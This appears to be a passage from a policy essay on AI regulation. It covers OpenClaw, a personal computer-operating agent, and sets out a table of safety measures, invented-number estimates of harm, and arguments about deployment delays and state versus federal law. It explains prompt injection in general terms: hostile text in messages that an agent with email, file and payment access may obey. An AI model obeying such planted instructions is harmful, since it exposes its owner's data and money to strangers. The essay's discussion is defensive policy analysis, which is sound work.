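OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, is the closest thing to an AI license. People can get more help with security work if they prove their identity, and the program also checks what they want to do. These checks are more useful against deliberate misuse than against honest mistakes.

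Requiring a general license would also shut out some of the people who have no lawyer or friend to ask, or send them to open models that need no license. Licenses make more sense in jobs that already require them, such as medicine, and for a few dangerous capabilities.

### A personal agent with access to email, files and payments

OpenClaw is a free program that lets an AI model operate a person's computer, read messages and act on the owner's behalf. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it in November 2025 under another name. Its popularity surged in late January 2026, when more than 100,000 people bookmarked it on the software site GitHub within days, though bookmarks measure interest rather than use. Security researchers then found that many owners had left their copies open to strangers on the internet. China's industry ministry issued a warning in early February, after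 the surge.

An AI agent that reads text written by strangers may treat something in it as an instruction from its owner. If the agent can also open private files and spend money, it can do serious damage in seconds.

| Measure | What it could mean for a personal agent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safer defaults | The agent can read mail, but can't send, delete or pay until the owner allows it | Owners who allow everything on the first day |
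| Staged release | It drafts messages, then sends them with approval, then makes small payments | Modified copies that skip the stages |
| Testing before deployment | Testers plant false instructions in sample messages and count how often the agent obeys | Add-ons that strangers write later |
| Incident reporting | The maker and the model company report stolen data and money | Losses that owners never notice |
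| Restricted capabilities | It pays only from a separate account with a low limit | Damage done through email alone |
| Liability and insurance | Whoever sells the agent pays for losses from its defects | Free software from volunteers, which the new EU rules exempt |
| User license | Owners pass a short test before they connect a bank account | Mistakes by people who pass |

The first few measures could work well together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people use such an agent, each agent reads 50 messages a day, and one message in 10,000 contains a hostile instruction. Each agent will read about 1.8 hostile instructions a year. If it follows 1 percent of them, about 18,000 owners a year will be harmed. If owners must approve every risky action and refuse four out of five of the bad ones, the number drops to about 3,700. If better training also halves how often the agent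 follows hostile instructions, the number drops to about 1,800.

Approval is the least certain of these steps. If an agent asks for permission fifty times a day, its owner gets used to clicking "yes", much as a lawyer with a good research tool may stop checking its results. The agent should therefore ask rarely, and only about actions that are hard to undo, such as sending money or deleting files.

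OpenClaw had an accidental user license at first, because people needed some technical skill to install it. That didn't prevent the exposed copies.

Since anyone can copy and change the program, rules for its author would reach only some users. But most agents depend on services run by a few large companies, including the AI model, email and banking. The model company can make its model better at ignoring hostile text, and every copy of the program that uses it benefits the same day. Banks can limit an agent's spending. American law already caps a credit-card holder's loss from unauthorized charges at $50, which gives banks a strong reason to detect fraud. It is less clear whether a charge is unauthorized if the owner gave the agent the card, and lawmakers could usefully settle that before many more people give agents their cards.

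The current incident laws would probably not cover any of this, because their thresholds are written for catastrophes. Emptying 18,000 inboxes would not qualify unless someone was hurt.

### The case against slowing deployment

Some of these measures delay useful products, and the people harmed by the delay are hard to identify, as they were with late drug approvals. Suppose a medical AI would save 1,000 lives a year but has a one-in-ten chance of a hidden fault that would kill 10,000 people before anyone found it. Delaying its release by six months for testing would lead to 500 deaths that the AI could have prevented. If the test has a 50% chance of catching the fault when it exists, testing would prevent 500 deaths on average (0.1 × 10,000 × 0.5), the same number that the delay causes.

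Whether a long wait before release is justified depends mostly on how much damage a fault can do before someone fixes it. For most uses of a chatbot, a company can correct a mistake within days, so a long wait is hard to justify if somebody is watching for harm. A wait makes much more sense before a company publishes the weights of a model that is good at hacking, because the company can't take them back.

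A company that delays alone may also lose its users to a less careful rival. A rule that covers every seller in a market solves this problem at home, and the EU's duties apply to foreign companies that offer models there. But such rules do not stop people from downloading a foreign open-weight model. In testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer warned Congress that a patchwork of state laws would weaken the United States in its competition with China. The White House proposed a federal standard in March 2026 that would override state AI rules, after two earlier attempts in Congress had failed (Hayden, 2026, in *Patchwork or Consensus?*).

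California, New York and Illinois share their main definitions, so the patchwork of state laws is less chaotic than it may seem. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes an emerging consensus on published safety plans. Writing a plan and reporting serious failures presumably costs little for companies that spend billions on computing. Compulsory outside testing could slow them much more, especially if there are too few qualified testers.

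Critics also argue that governments know too little to write good rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and twelve colleagues, accepts that early rules can entrench bad policies but warns that late ones can leave people unprotected. It favors laws like SB 53 because they produce evidence for better laws later. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, which may be relevant because companies tend to prefer disclosure to stricter rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

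SB 53 shows how quickly a rule can become outdated as products change. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and ten months later it failed to cover the Hugging Face break-in. The British Parliament had the same problem with the Locomotive Act, which it wrote for steam engines. But SB 53 failed because it required too little, and a weaker law would have missed the break-in too. California had no quick way to change which companies the law covers. Its technology department can advise the legislature on this, whereas New York's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation.
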